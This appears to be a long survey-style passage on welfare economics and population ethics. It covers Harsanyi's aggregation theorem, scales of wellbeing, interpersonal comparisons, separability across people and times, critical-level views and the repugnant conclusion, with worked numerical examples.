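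We can also get a scale by adding up the parts of a life, if each part contributes to the life's value independently of the others. Greaves thinks this condition is implausible for ingredients such as health, education and the size of one's house. Adler considers adding over time, as health economists do when they score the quality of each year of life between 0 and 1 and add up the scores. Suppose ten years with a stiff knee are exactly as good for someone as eight healthy years. If every healthy year adds the same amount of good, a year with a stiff knee adds 0.8 of that amount.

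This scale could differ from the one based on risk. Suppose ten years with a stiff knee are also as good for her as a 90% chance of ten healthy years and a 10% chance of dying now. Her expectational utility for the ten years with a stiff knee is then 0.9 of the way from death to ten healthy years, while the good in her life, added up over time, is 0.8 of the way. A prioritarian could measure her wellbeing by this sum and say that risk to her wellbeing is bad.

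This is the most promising of the three candidates, because we can ask how many healthy years are as good as ten impaired ones without mentioning risk. But Broome's 1992 argument challenges it with a principle of temporal good, which treats times much as the principle of personal good treats people. If this principle holds and every healthy year counts equally, the figures of 0.8 and 0.9 can't both be right, and the prioritarian still lacks a measure of goodness that differs from the utility function.

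### Whether the dispute is only about words

Greaves thinks Harsanyi and his critics were arguing about a word whose meaning was not yet fixed. She imagines a team storing cubic boxes in a room with several doorways. One member asks whether doubling a box's size doubles the width of the doorway it needs. If "twice as big" means twice as wide, the answer is yes. If it means twice the volume, a doorway about 1.26 times as wide is enough. The team agrees about which box is bigger, but the question has no answer until somebody explains what "twice as big" means.

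In her view, "wellbeing" was imprecise in this way before decision theory. People may have agreed about which lives were better for those who lived them, but usage didn't settle which of the several scales that fit this order the word referred to. Harsanyi could legitimately choose one, as physicists writing textbooks choose between two meanings of "mass" that Newton's followers had no need to distinguish. The choice must respect what people already mean. Defining "the eradication of poverty" as having a powerful particle accelerator, for example, would not make building one a success against poverty. But if the scale based on risk was one of the meanings that usage allowed, Harsanyi only made the word more precise.

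Greaves traces the dispute to opposite assumptions about meaning. Harsanyi may have thought that a concept has content only if we can measure it, and choices between gambles give us a measurement. Sen imagined a conversation in which a character who speaks for him says that his welfare numbers reflect introspection. Greaves rejects both standards. The demand for measurement is too strict, because it would rule out "mass", which we can't define without other theoretical terms such as "force". Introspection is too lenient, because anyone could claim to know by introspection whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg", a word Greaves made up.

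To work out what "wellbeing" referred to, Greaves asks which scale would make most of what people say about wellbeing true, and which is a natural quantity rather than an arbitrary construction. The scale based on risk does well on the first test, because it comes from judgements about how much one change matters compared with another. A physical measure of happiness might do better on the second. The squares or square roots of utilities do worse, because there is no independent way to specify them. She tentatively concludes that the word had no determinate reference, which would make the dispute a minor one about the meaning of a word.

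This seems right about two people who accept the same ranking of all prospects, like the utilitarian and the prioritarian who agree about the surgeon's patients. No choice they could make, and no comparison of outcomes, depends on which scale they use. But they give different reasons for the ranking. The utilitarian says that the outcome with two stiff knees contains more wellbeing, and the prioritarian says that it spreads wellbeing more evenly. If Greaves is right, neither reason is determinately correct. That is a serious problem for a prioritarian who thinks that moral concern is about giving priority to the worse off.

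The diagnosis doesn't apply to Teresa. She can measure the boys' wellbeing by their expectational utilities, as Harsanyi would, and still disagree with him about which medicine is better. They disagree about the ranking, so no definition will resolve the disagreement.

The diagnosis also depends on how loose our ordinary comparisons are. Greaves accepts that $100 obviously makes a bigger difference to someone very poor than to someone comfortably off. If enough firm judgements like this conflicted with the scale based on risk, Harsanyi's definition would, after all, describe something other than what we ordinarily mean by amounts of goodness. Nobody seems to have found such a conflict, partly because extra money also tends to be worth less to richer people on a scale based on risk.

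### Comparing one person's scale with another's

Even if utility measures each person's wellbeing on her own scale, the theorem doesn't tell us how Ann's scale compares with Bob's. Mongin (1994) states Harsanyi's result in its weighted form, in which general utility is

$$u = \sum_i a_i u_i + b.$$

Suppose Ann's and Bob's scales both run from 0 to 1, and the weights that fit the general ranking are 2 for Ann and 1 for Bob. Going from worst outcome to best may give Ann twice as much good as Bob, with everyone's good counting equally. Or it may give them the same amount, with Ann's good counting double. The ranking is the same either way, as with Arrow's squares.

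Greaves concedes this half of the criticism. Harsanyi's theorem supports at most what Weymark called "weighted utilitarian" rules. We could make the weights equal by also requiring impartiality, meaning that swapping Ann's and Bob's levels of wellbeing makes an outcome neither better nor worse. But we can apply this requirement only if we already know when Ann is as well off as Bob.

Harsanyi thought that we compare people's wellbeing by imagination. To compare his benefit from a new car with a friend's benefit from a new sailboat, he would imagine having taken up sailing and acquired his friend's skill. Weymark explains that Harsanyi regarded such comparisons as factual because he thought that everyone's wellbeing depends in the same way on their social and biological characteristics. Mongin counts this as one of Harsanyi's three main arguments for utilitarianism, alongside the two theorems.

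Later writers developed the idea into *extended preferences*, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, raise a problem for such preferences related to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's preferences meets a short list of reasonable conditions. They recommend rules that break one of his conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two.

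Comparing utilities between people is less of a problem if utility represents goodness. If there is a fact about whether Ann's life is better than Bob's, we don't have to combine everyone's opinions about it. McCarthy and colleagues assume a single ranking of lives and of gambles between lives, regardless of who lives them. If that ranking is coherent, it gives us one utility function, on which 0.7 means the same for Ann as for Bob. But the comparability comes from assuming a single ranking, and a sceptic about comparing people will reject that assumption.

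Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* that the theorem gives meaning to comparisons between different people's good. When we judge that a benefit to Ann counts for more than a benefit to Bob, we are also judging that it is the greater benefit. He concludes that "ethical judgements help to determine our metric of good". We choose the units for measuring each person's good so that general good is their sum, with no separate weights.

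This makes it hard to describe a biased person. Suppose a doctor thinks that foreign patients' pain is just as intense and just as bad for them as anyone else's, but gives it half the weight. On Broome's proposal, the doctor's ranking implies that the pain is half as bad for them, which the doctor denies. Broome can answer that only the correct ranking determines how large benefits are. But then we can't state the view that some people's good counts for more, and impartiality becomes true by definition.

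The philosopher Jacob Nebel rejects Broome's proposal for a different reason. In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022), he defends Harsanyi's belief that the theorem and its weighted sum don't require comparisons between people. He treats the weights as constants with units, like those in physics, and not as pure numbers. Similarly, a grocery bill multiplies kilograms of flour by a price per kilogram and litres of milk by a price per litre, then adds the results in dollars. This doesn't require comparing a kilogram of flour with a litre of milk.

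If Nebel is right, a weight converts units of Ann's good into units of general good. We can then use the weights to work out which benefits to Ann and Bob add equally to general good, just as we can use prices to work out how much flour costs the same as a litre of milk. But those benefits need not be equally large. So a weighted sum can exist without any comparison of wellbeing between people, and its existence can't give those comparisons their meaning. To get from the weighted sum to utilitarianism, we would still need some independent way to compare people's wellbeing.

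### Giving everyone a scale from 0 to 1

Some economists avoid comparing people by fixing the weights with a rule. *Relative utilitarianism* gives each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and her best outcome a utility of 1, and then adds up the utilities. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive two versions from Harsanyi's theorem. They begin with a planner whose ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms, respects unanimous preferences and doesn't depend on who has which preferences. They then consider two further conditions:

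- The planner's ranking of the available options depends only on people's preferences about those options.
- Removing an option never changes how the planner ranks the others.

No rule satisfies both of these conditions together with the rest. If we weaken the condition about removing options, we have to set each person's 0 and 1 by the worst and best *available* options. If we weaken the condition about preferences instead, we have to set them by the worst and best of all *possible* options.

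These versions can give opposite answers. Peitler and Schlag take an example from the economist David Pearce in which five children face two options. In one, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies a terrible death from an illness. In the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we scale each child's utility using only the available options, each of the four has a utility of 1 with the extra toy and 0 without it, while the fifth has 0 if she dies and 1 if she lives. The total is 4 for letting her die and 1 for curing her.

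If we add four more possible outcomes, in each of which one of the other children dies instead, death becomes the 0 on every child's scale, and losing one toy out of 1,001 barely lowers a child's score. The total for letting the fifth child die is still 4, but the total for curing her is now nearly 5. So getting the right answer depends on including outcomes that nobody can bring about.

The wider version has the reverse problem, because its weights depend on which outcomes we count as possible. Suppose we discover a possible outcome so bad for Ann that it doubles the distance between her worst and her best. On the new scale, every difference between her other outcomes is half as large, so the benefit of treating her knee counts for half as much against a benefit to Bob, although nothing in her life has changed.

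Karni and Weymark show that we can derive equal weights from a single set of individual preferences, though Mongin had claimed that this requires a rule covering many possible sets. They also discuss a reply to Sen and Weymark that the economist Ken Binmore has defended, on which a social observer's choices reveal comparisons between people. This reply is close to Broome's proposal, but it uses choices instead of judgements about betterness. It has the same weakness, because an observer's choices show how much weight she gives to each person's gains, which may differ from how large she thinks those gains are.

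Scales from 0 to 1 make sense as a way to give people an equal say. In range voting, each voter scores every candidate between 0 and 1 and the highest total wins, so no voter can gain influence by claiming to care more. As a measure of goodness, such a scale implies that the difference between worst and best is equally large for everyone, which is plainly false if the scale covers only the available options. If Ann might lose a leg and Bob might get a mild headache, losing the leg would get the same weight on her scale as the headache gets on his.

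The implication is much more plausible if the options include every life anyone could lead, with its talents, tastes and illnesses. Everyone's scale would then run from the same worst life to the same best life. But this works only if each of those two lives is as good for Ann as for Bob, and that is the kind of comparison between people the rule was supposed to avoid.

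## Separability across people and changing populations

The additive view adds up different people's good, so it needs a common scale. It also requires that we can judge what happens to some people without considering how the rest fare, a property economists call *separability*.

Broome defines separability across people by comparing four distributions of wellbeing. Suppose Ann and Bob will have either 5 each or 9 and 2 respectively, while Carol has either 1 or 10. The table gives two scores for each distribution. The first is the sum of the square roots of people's wellbeing. The second, Broome's example, multiplies the wellbeing of the two people in each pair and adds up the products.

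| Ann and Bob | Carol | Sum of square roots | Sum of pairwise products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1 | 5.47 | 35 |
| 9 and 2 | 1 | 5.41 | 29 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 7.63 | 125 |
| 9 and 2 | 10 | 7.58 | 128 |

With square roots, 5 each is better for the group whatever Carol has. With pairwise products, 5 each is better if Carol has 1 and worse if she has 10. Ann and Bob are a *separable* group if Carol's level never reverses a comparison like this one, and a ranking is *strongly separable* if every group is separable. The pairwise formula isn't strongly separable, but it isn't obviously bad. It treats everyone alike, goes up whenever someone gains, and favours moving wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one.

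In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that, for three or more people and a continuous ranking, strong separability holds exactly when we can write the value of a distribution as a sum with one function per person:

$$V = v_1(w_1) + v_2(w_2) + \dots + v_n(w_n).$$

We can use a change in Carol's wellbeing to measure changes in Ann's and Bob's. Suppose raising Carol from 1 to 10 exactly makes up for lowering Ann from 9 to 5. By separability, this is true whatever Bob's wellbeing is. We can then find further successive drops in Ann's wellbeing that the same rise makes up for, and do the same for Bob. Each person's function changes by the same amount over each of these drops. The method needs a third person because, with only two, separability requires little more than that a gain for one is better whatever the other has.

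A strongly separable ranking may have no value function if it is not continuous. *Leximin*, for example, ranks distributions by how well off the worst-off person is, and breaks ties by the second worst off, then the third, and so on. It is strongly separable, but no value function represents it, because the smallest gain to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to those above her.

### People and states in a grid

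Debreu's theorem doesn't show whether betterness is separable. Broome thinks the best argument for separability comes from Harsanyi's theorem, since a sum of personal utilities is separable if each person's utility depends only on her own wellbeing. That argument relies on all the expected utility axioms. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, start from much weaker premises.

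We can represent a prospect as a grid with a row for each state of nature, a column for each person, and a level of wellbeing in each cell. Under a rule about rows, one prospect is better than another if its outcome is better in some state and at least as good in all the others. The rule about columns is the anteriority axiom, under which two prospects are equally good if each person has the same chance of each level of wellbeing in both. We can test the pairwise formula against these rules using prospects that depend on a fair coin toss. The numbers give the wellbeing of Ann, Bob and Carol, in that order.

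| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | 5, 5, 1 | 9, 2, 10 |
| Prospect B | 9, 2, 1 | 5, 5, 10 |

Under the pairwise formula, A has the better outcome on heads, by 35 to 29, and on tails, by 128 to 125, so A is better by the row rule. But in both prospects Ann has an even chance of 5 or 9, Bob of 5 or 2, and Carol of 1 or 10, so the prospects are equally good by the column rule. We can construct a pair like this for any ranking that isn't separable, so the two rules together imply separability.

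Debreu's theorem then gives a sum within each state. To get a sum across states, Gustafsson and colleagues move everything into one cell. Suppose value is total wellbeing, and Ann has 3 and Bob has 4 on heads, while Ann has 2 and Bob has 6 on tails.

1. Within each state, give the whole total to one person: (7, 0) on heads and (0, 8) on tails. Each state is as good as before, so by the row rule the prospect is too.
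2. Exchange Bob's two levels, which gives (7, 8) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. His chances are the same, so the column rule applies.
3. Give Ann the total on heads, which gives (15, 0) on heads and (0, 0) on tails.

Any prospect is therefore as good as one with the grid's total in a single cell, and ranking prospects by that total is the same as ranking them by expected total wellbeing. General betterness thus satisfies the independence axiom, which is not one of the premises. The proof assumes that some change in one person's wellbeing could make up for any gains or losses to everyone else. In 2015 Mongin and Marcus Pivato reached a similar result without taking probabilities as given, again without assuming that each person's ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms.

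Anyone who judges equality by final outcomes will reject the column rule, because she prefers people to share the same luck.

### Average views and the ancient Egyptians

So far, every outcome has contained the same people. When the population can vary, separability means that adding the same group of people to two outcomes never changes which outcome is better.

Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, violates separability across people. Suppose 99 people have lived, with an average wellbeing of 10, and we can add one person at 30. The average rises to 10.2, so adding her counts as good. If the 99 averaged 50, the average would fall to 49.8, so adding her would count as bad. Yet her life is the same in both cases and affects nobody else, and the 99 may have died thousands of years ago. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Parfit made it famous by pointing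 out that whether you should have a child can't depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

The average view has another consequence that is at least as hard to accept. If ten people each have a wellbeing of 10, adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5. So on this view, it is better to add one person whose life is bad for her than two people whose lives are good for them.

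Kalle Grill tried to avoid the Egyptology objection by averaging wellbeing within each generation and adding up the averages. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, reply that whether an ancient Mesoamerican should have a child would still depend on how well the Egyptians of her day were doing, though she could never have heard of them. They also show that the view can count a change that is worse for everyone as an improvement. Suppose Carol (31) and Bob (21) are born in one period and Ann (11) in the next. The averages are 26 and 11, for a total of 37. Now delay Bob's birth to the second period and take one unit from each person. The averages become 30 and 15, for a total of 45.

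### One neutral level

Full separability rules out these views. Only one family of views remains if we also assume that the ranking is complete and continuous, that it treats everyone alike, and that a gain for one person is an improvement if nobody loses.

For any fixed number of people, Debreu's theorem gives a sum, with the same function $v$ for everyone. To compare populations of different sizes, we need a level $c$ at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. By separability, $c$ can't depend on who else exists. We can therefore pad the smaller population with people at $c$ until the two are the same size, and then compare the sums. Subtracting $v(c)$ from each person's term does the padding automatically:

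$$V = \sum_i \big[v(w_i) - v(c)\big].$$

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson call $c$ the *critical level*, and Broome calls it the neutral level. If $v$ is a straight line, each person contributes her wellbeing minus $c$. Suppose $c$ is 10. Five people at 30 are then worth 100 and twelve people at 18 are worth 96, so the smaller population is better, even though its total wellbeing is 150 and the larger population's is 216. If $v$ flattens as wellbeing rises, the view is prioritarian.

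Many people think instead that adding a person is neutral across a wide range of levels of wellbeing. In Jan Narveson's phrase, we favour "making people happy" but are "neutral about making happy people". Broome shares this intuition but argues against it in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*. If adding a person at level 10 and adding the same person at level 1 each left the world exactly as good as before, the two resulting worlds would be equally good. But the world where she is at level 10 is plainly better.

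We could say instead that adding someone within the range is incommensurable with not adding her. In an example from Cullity's (2005) review of *Weighing Lives*, the range runs from 0 to 10. One outcome has four people at 10, 10, 5 and 5. The other has three people at 10, 10 and 1, so the third person has lost 4 and the fourth doesn't exist. The loss is bad and the fourth person's absence is supposed to be neutral, so the second outcome should be worse. But its value is 21 against 30 if the neutral level is 0, and −9 against −10 if it is 10. The ranking reverses, so neither outcome is better. Broome calls this neutrality *greedy*, because a bad change combined with a neutral one can produce an outcome that isn't worse.

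Cullity shows that the trouble doesn't come from adding. In the table, a dash means that the person never exists.

| | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 1 | – |
| G | 1 | – | 10 |
| H | – | 10 | 1 |

Only Ann exists in both F and G, and F is better for her. If creating or not creating the others is neutral, F is better than G. By the same reasoning, G is better than H because it is better for Carol, and H is better than F because it is better for Bob. These comparisons form a circle, and we reached them without adding up people's wellbeing.

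### How high the neutral level should be

In *Weighing Lives*, Broome concluded that the value of a population is the sum of the amounts by which each person's lifetime wellbeing exceeds a single neutral level. He thinks this level is vague. He also regards total and critical-level utilitarianism as the same theory, because we can set the zero of wellbeing at the neutral level. In his view, the only real disagreement is over what sort of life is neutral.

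That disagreement matters because of Parfit's *repugnant conclusion*, that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Suppose a life at level 0 is only just worth continuing. Ten billion people at 100 have a total of one trillion, so if the neutral level is also 0, any more than a trillion people at 1 would be better.

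Broome's two levels can differ, because a life might be worth continuing even if it would have been better not to start it. If the neutral level is 20, no number of people at 1 can be better than the ten billion, because each person added at 1 makes the world worse. To be better, the larger population must have lives above 20, perhaps 800 billion people or slightly more at 21, which is easier to accept.

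But a high neutral level makes the opposite problem worse. If the neutral level is 20, ten billion people in terrible suffering, at −100, have a total value of −1.2 trillion. More than 1.2 trillion people at 19 would be worse, although they all have lives well worth continuing. Lowering the neutral level makes this conclusion easier to accept but the repugnant conclusion harder to accept. Baker (2024) reports that many philosophers still think we must avoid both the repugnant conclusion and its negative counterpart, on which enough barely bad lives would be worse than any number of hellish ones. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, point out that formal results show we can't avoid the repugnant conclusion without rejecting some other principle.

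Separability is one principle we could reject. Broome recommends that population ethicists consider formulas like the one used earlier for long pains, which multiplies intensity by $t/(t+1)$. Here $t$ becomes the number of people, and their wellbeing replaces intensity. Any number of people at 1 then has a value below 1, while ten billion at 100 have a value of almost 100. For unequal populations we can use average wellbeing, which makes the value the total divided by one more than the number of people. One person at 3 is then better than two people at 2, because the values are 1.5 and 1.33. If 98 others exist at 0, the values become 0.030 and 0.040, so two people at 2 are better. The formula avoids the repugnant conclusion, but the Egyptology objection applies to it.

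### Ann, who might never exist

Gustafsson and colleagues extend their theorem to changing populations and weaken the column rule. Their motivating example again uses a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| F | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann never exists, Bob 7 |
| G | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Ann never exists, Bob 1 |

The choice doesn't affect Ann, who exists only on heads and has wellbeing 1 there under both F and G. Bob exists for certain and has an even chance of 1 or 7 under F, and of 1 or 9 under G. G is therefore better for him on any sensible theory of risk, including Buchak's. But expected average wellbeing is 4 under F and 3 under G, so average utilitarianism ranks F higher even though G is better for the only person affected.

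Their weakened rule says that a prospect like G is better. It applies only if three conditions hold:

- The same people exist in each state under both prospects.
- Anyone who might not exist is unaffected, and has the same level wherever she exists.
- One rearrangement of the states, the same for everybody who is certain to exist, leaves each of them at least as well off as under the other prospect.

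This rule never requires us to compare existing with not existing. Together with the row rule and some mild assumptions about certain outcomes, it implies that we should rank prospects by the expected value of the critical-level sum.

As before, the proof moves people's contributions between states. Suppose someone exists only on tails, at wellbeing level 30. Adding her on heads at the neutral level does not change the value of the prospect. She now exists for certain, so we can swap her two levels, giving her 30 on heads and the neutral level on tails. This moves her contribution from tails to heads, because she contributes nothing at the neutral level. Once we have gathered every contribution in one state, we can rank the prospects by their sums in that state.

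The theorem leaves both the neutral level and the function $v$ open, so it doesn't settle whether utilitarianism or prioritarianism is correct. As Gustafsson and colleagues stress, no single premise forbids the egalitarian preference for two people sharing the same luck, but the premises together do. An egalitarian can also resist the example, since Bob gets his 9 in the state where Ann exists and has 1, and gets his 7 under F when nobody is worse off than he is. If inequality is bad enough, F might be better.

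### Large worlds

Even people who reject separability may end up ranking real options much as an additive view would. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, consider a *background population*, the people and animals who will have lived however we choose. Suppose there are $N$ of them, with average wellbeing $c$, and our choice adds $n$ people with total wellbeing $T$. The overall average then exceeds $c$ by

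$$\frac{T - cn}{N + n}.$$

The numerator is the critical-level value of the people we add, with the background average as the critical level. If $N$ is enormous, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the average view ranks the options as the critical-level view does. For example, one person at 30 has a higher average than three people at 18, but with a background average of 10, the critical-level values are 20 and 24. The average view also ranks the three people higher if the background contains more than nine people.

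Many egalitarian views behave similarly. Suppose a view subtracts a penalty for the gaps in wellbeing between people. If nearly everyone belongs to the background, almost all of a new person's gaps are with background people, so her penalty depends almost entirely on her own wellbeing, and the view approaches a prioritarian sum. One exception is a view that multiplies each person's wellbeing by a weight that shrinks geometrically from the worst off upwards. In a large world, it approaches a form of leximin.

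The real background population is very large. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in a preprint of the same paper, cite estimates that about 100 billion humans have ever lived. If only mammals count, and 100 billion of them have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out, with a tenth dying each year, about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ have lived. Weighted by lifespan and cortical neuron count, they are still equivalent to over 20 trillion humans. Small wild animals live short lives, so their average wellbeing is probably close to zero. An average utilitarian's critical level would then also be close to zero, so she would face the repugnant conclusion, which she probably hoped to avoid.

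Someone who ranks outcomes by average welfare could restrict the average to people and animals her choice can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that two people who follow this rule can end up with an outcome they both consider worse than another they could have had. Alice first chooses whether to create one person at welfare 0, who will be dead before Ben chooses, or one at −1, who will still be alive then. Ben can create three people at 5 or one at 6. If Alice creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that life and creates the one person at 6, for an average of 3 from Alice's standpoint. If she creates the person at −1, Ben has to include that life, so he creates the three people at 5, for an average of 3.5. Alice therefore creates the person at −1, although she and Ben accept the same theory, know the same facts, and would both have ranked the person at 0 and the three at 5 higher.

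How large the background must be depends on the choice, so the convergence is weaker for decisions that might affect trillions of future lives.

### Equality and variety as relations between lives

The best reason to reject separability is that some values seem to depend on how lives compare, not on any single life. Equality between Ann and Bob, for example, depends on both of their lives. Variety is similar. A thousand different good lives may be better than a thousand near-copies of the best one, and if so, the value of adding a life depends on what the others are like.

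Parfit thought that egalitarian views of this kind face a *levelling-down objection*. If we make the better off worse off and help nobody, inequality falls, so an egalitarian must say the outcome is better in one respect. Broome answers that levelling down doesn't raise any term in the pairwise formula. We can also rewrite any formula that favours equality, including the prioritarian's, as total wellbeing minus a penalty for inequality, and levelling down lowers that penalty too. So the objection gives no reason to prefer separable views.

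Broome keeps separability by counting unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it, as with the patient who doesn't get the kidney. The ranking is then separable in people's levels of wellbeing, but we can't work out Ann's level without knowing how others fare. The value of variety, such as biodiversity, is harder to divide among individuals in this way.

The Egyptology objection has little force against the most plausible egalitarian views. Tarsney and colleagues grant that inequality might matter only between people who stand in some significant relation, such as trading or sharing a political community. We could value a population at its total wellbeing minus a small penalty for the gap in wellbeing between each related pair. A baby's relations to its neighbours would then matter, but the ancient Egyptians would be irrelevant. A large background population wouldn't turn this view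 into a prioritarian one either, since most of the background has no relation to anyone we might affect.

This view still conflicts with the column rule. If Ann and Bob are neighbours, the view ranks a toss that gives them opposite luck below one that gives them the same luck, though neither toss is worse for either of them.

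## Separability across times

So far, we have represented a population as a list of people, with one number for how well each person's whole life goes. But lives extend over time, and different lives cover different times. Broome pictures a population as a grid with a row for each person and a column for each time. Each cell contains the person's wellbeing at that time, or a mark showing that she isn't alive then.

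We can add up the grid in two orders. We can work out how good things are at each time, counting everyone alive then, and combine the results across times. Economists usually evaluate policies this way, and we do something similar when we say that a country's health has improved since last year. Or we can work out how good each person's life is as a whole and combine the results across people.

Starting with times works only if times are *separable*. This means that we can judge how good things are at one time without knowing about any other time, and that these judgements together determine how good the whole grid is. If $c_t$ is the column for time $t$, the value of the grid must have the form

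$$V = F\big(v_1(c_1),\, v_2(c_2),\, \dots,\, v_T(c_T)\big),$$

where $F$ rises whenever any of the values inside it rises. Starting with lives requires the same of the rows. Broome accepts that lives are separable, because the principle of personal good implies that general good depends only on how good things are for each person. He denies that times are.

### Two histories that tie at every moment

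Broome's argument compares two histories. In this version, each column covers twenty years, and everyone alive has a wellbeing of 5 per column.

| | Years 1–20 | Years 21–40 | Years 41–60 | Years 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lives | Ann 5, Bob 5 | Ann 5, Bob 5 | Carol 5, Dan 5 | Carol 5, Dan 5 |
| Long lives | Ann 5, Bob 5 | Ann 5, Bob 5 | Ann 5, Bob 5 | Ann 5, Bob 5 |

In the first history, Carol and Dan come into existence at the midnight when Ann and Bob die, so exactly two people are alive at every moment in both histories. The two histories resemble a country before and after its birth and death rates fall. A real country's population also grows during that change, because its death rate falls before its birth rate.

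At any moment, both histories contain two people at the same level, so if times are separable, the histories are equally good. But most people would say the second is better, because people in it live for eighty years instead of forty. Broome concludes that times are not separable.

Valuing each time separately captures part of the benefit of a longer life. If Ann lives for another forty years, her wellbeing in those years goes into the total. But the total rises by just as much if Ann dies and Carol takes her place with the same wellbeing. The method therefore cannot count extending a life as better than replacing it with a new one.

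### Separatism

You could reply that longevity doesn't matter in this way. Broome calls this view *separatism*. A separatist cares about the wellbeing that exists at each time but not about which pieces of it belong to the same life.

Parfit's work on personal identity offers some support for separatism. He argued that the identity of a person over time matters less than we suppose, and that divisions within a life are in some ways like divisions between lives. Separatism is more extreme, because it implies that the connections within a life make no difference to how good a history is. In *Utilitarian metaphysics?*, Broome (1991) sketches how a "disuniting" theory of persons might lead to the utilitarian claim that only the total of good matters, without endorsing the theory or the claim. He also warns that Parfit's view doesn't make distribution matter less, because if the morally significant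 units are stages of people, we can care about how good is distributed between them.

The simplest separatist theory is *complete utilitarianism*, which adds up every cell in the grid. Both histories total 40. Some people are committed to this theory for reasons unrelated to personal identity. They think that a life's value is the sum of the wellbeing in it and that a population's value is the sum of the values of its lives. They can still prefer the long lives by subtracting a critical level from the value of each life. With a critical level of 5, the two long lives are worth 15 each and the four short ones 5 each, so the long lives are better, by 30 to 20.

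Broome rejects separatism because it is implausible, but he doesn't claim to have refuted it. The example may also get some of its force from benefits it excludes. Longer lives usually bring less grief and allow longer projects, which would raise people's wellbeing at particular times, and it is hard to ignore these benefits when we compare the two histories.

### Giving longevity a date

Someone who values longevity might still try to defend separability across times by making longevity part of a person's wellbeing at each moment. For example, they could say that a person with a long life ahead of her is healthier today than someone without one. Broome does something similar with unfairness, which he counts as a harm to the person who suffers it. He doubts that treating longevity this way is justified, because longevity seems to belong to a life as a whole, and he also argues that it gives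 the wrong answers.

Suppose that two people are always alive. In one history, everyone lives for two years. In the other, one of the two people alive at any time lives for three years and the other for one. Over six years, the first history contains six people and the second contains eight, two long-lived and six short-lived. If longevity is valuable, the first history is better, because the same total years of life go to fewer people. But if we add each person's length of life to her wellbeing at every moment, the additions are equal, since 2 + 2 in the first history and 3 + 1 in the second both total 4. Broome reports that the additions are also equal if we use remaining life expectancy instead.

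This happens because a person who lives for three years is counted in each of them, so her longevity enters the total three times, which makes up for there being so few people like her. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, finds a similar problem in deciding whose lives to include in each period's average. Suppose we include people in every year they live through, and one person lives to 80 with a lifetime wellbeing of 90. Another will either live to 80 with a lifetime wellbeing of 50 or die at 70 with a wellbeing of 48. Her early death raises the sum of the yearly averages from 5,600 to 5,730, although it is worse for her and better for nobody. Grill therefore counts each life only in the year it begins.

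Deducting a fixed amount for each life, spread evenly over its years, would avoid the bias. The deductions at any moment would total 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 in the history of equal lives and 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 in the other, so the history of equal lives would rank higher. But it is hard to see this deduction as bad for the person at each moment, and it looks more like a critical level spread over the life.

Iwao Hirose also proposes subtracting the loss a person suffers by dying from the value of the time at which she dies. Broome, in *Population, separability, and discounting*, objects that this counts the loss twice. If Ann dies at forty instead of eighty, the grid already lacks the 10 units she would have had, and subtracting 10 more makes her death look twice as bad as it is. The method would then rank keeping her alive at −4 per column, for a total of 10 − 8 = 2, above letting her die, for a total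 of 10 − 10 = 0, although dying would be better for her.

Death may be bad for someone without being bad for them at any particular time. In *Whole-Life Welfarism*, Bramble (2014) imagines that Luna died last year and would otherwise have developed a love of poetry. She was no worse off while alive, and now she has no level of wellbeing. He concludes that her death made her life worse as a whole without making her worse off at any time.

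This is awkward for anyone who wants to publish yearly figures for the harm that disease does. Broome considers dating each harm by its cause, but causes overlap. Suppose epidemics strike a country of a million people in two successive years, each killing a tenth of the population. The first kills 100,000 people and the second kills 90,000. Without the first, the second would have killed 100,000, so the first added only 90,000 deaths to the total. The second also added 90,000, which makes 180,000, but 190,000 people died. The problem doesn't affect decisions. A government deciding whether to prevent the first epidemic needs to know only that doing so would save 90,000 lives.

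### Good at a time and good in a life

Separability across times is much more plausible within a single life of fixed length. Broome's *principle of temporal good* is based on this idea. According to this principle, two prospects are equally good for a person if they are equally good for her at each time, and one is better for her if it is better for her at some time and at least as good for her at every other time.

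If we join this principle to expected utility theory, a person's lifetime good becomes a sum over times, by the same reasoning that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk applied to fruit. Let a coin decide how Ann's life goes:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Same luck | Good youth, good old age | Bad youth, bad old age |
| Opposite luck | Good youth, bad old age | Bad youth, good old age |

Each option gives her an even chance of a good youth and an even chance of a good old age, so the principle implies that the two options are equally good for her. If her betterness relation is coherent, a good youth must therefore add the same amount to her life whether her old age is good or bad. Her lifetime utility is then a sum with one term for each period.

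This result lets Broome extend his argument for Bernoulli's hypothesis from people to times, but it requires Ann's two options to be equally good. Someone who thinks that a life with no good period is especially bad will prefer opposite luck and so reject the principle.

### The shape of a life

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, imagines two lives with equal amounts of momentary wellbeing in opposite orders. One begins in deprivation and ends with success and a peaceful retirement, and the other begins in bliss and ends in misery. He thinks most people would judge the improving life to be better.

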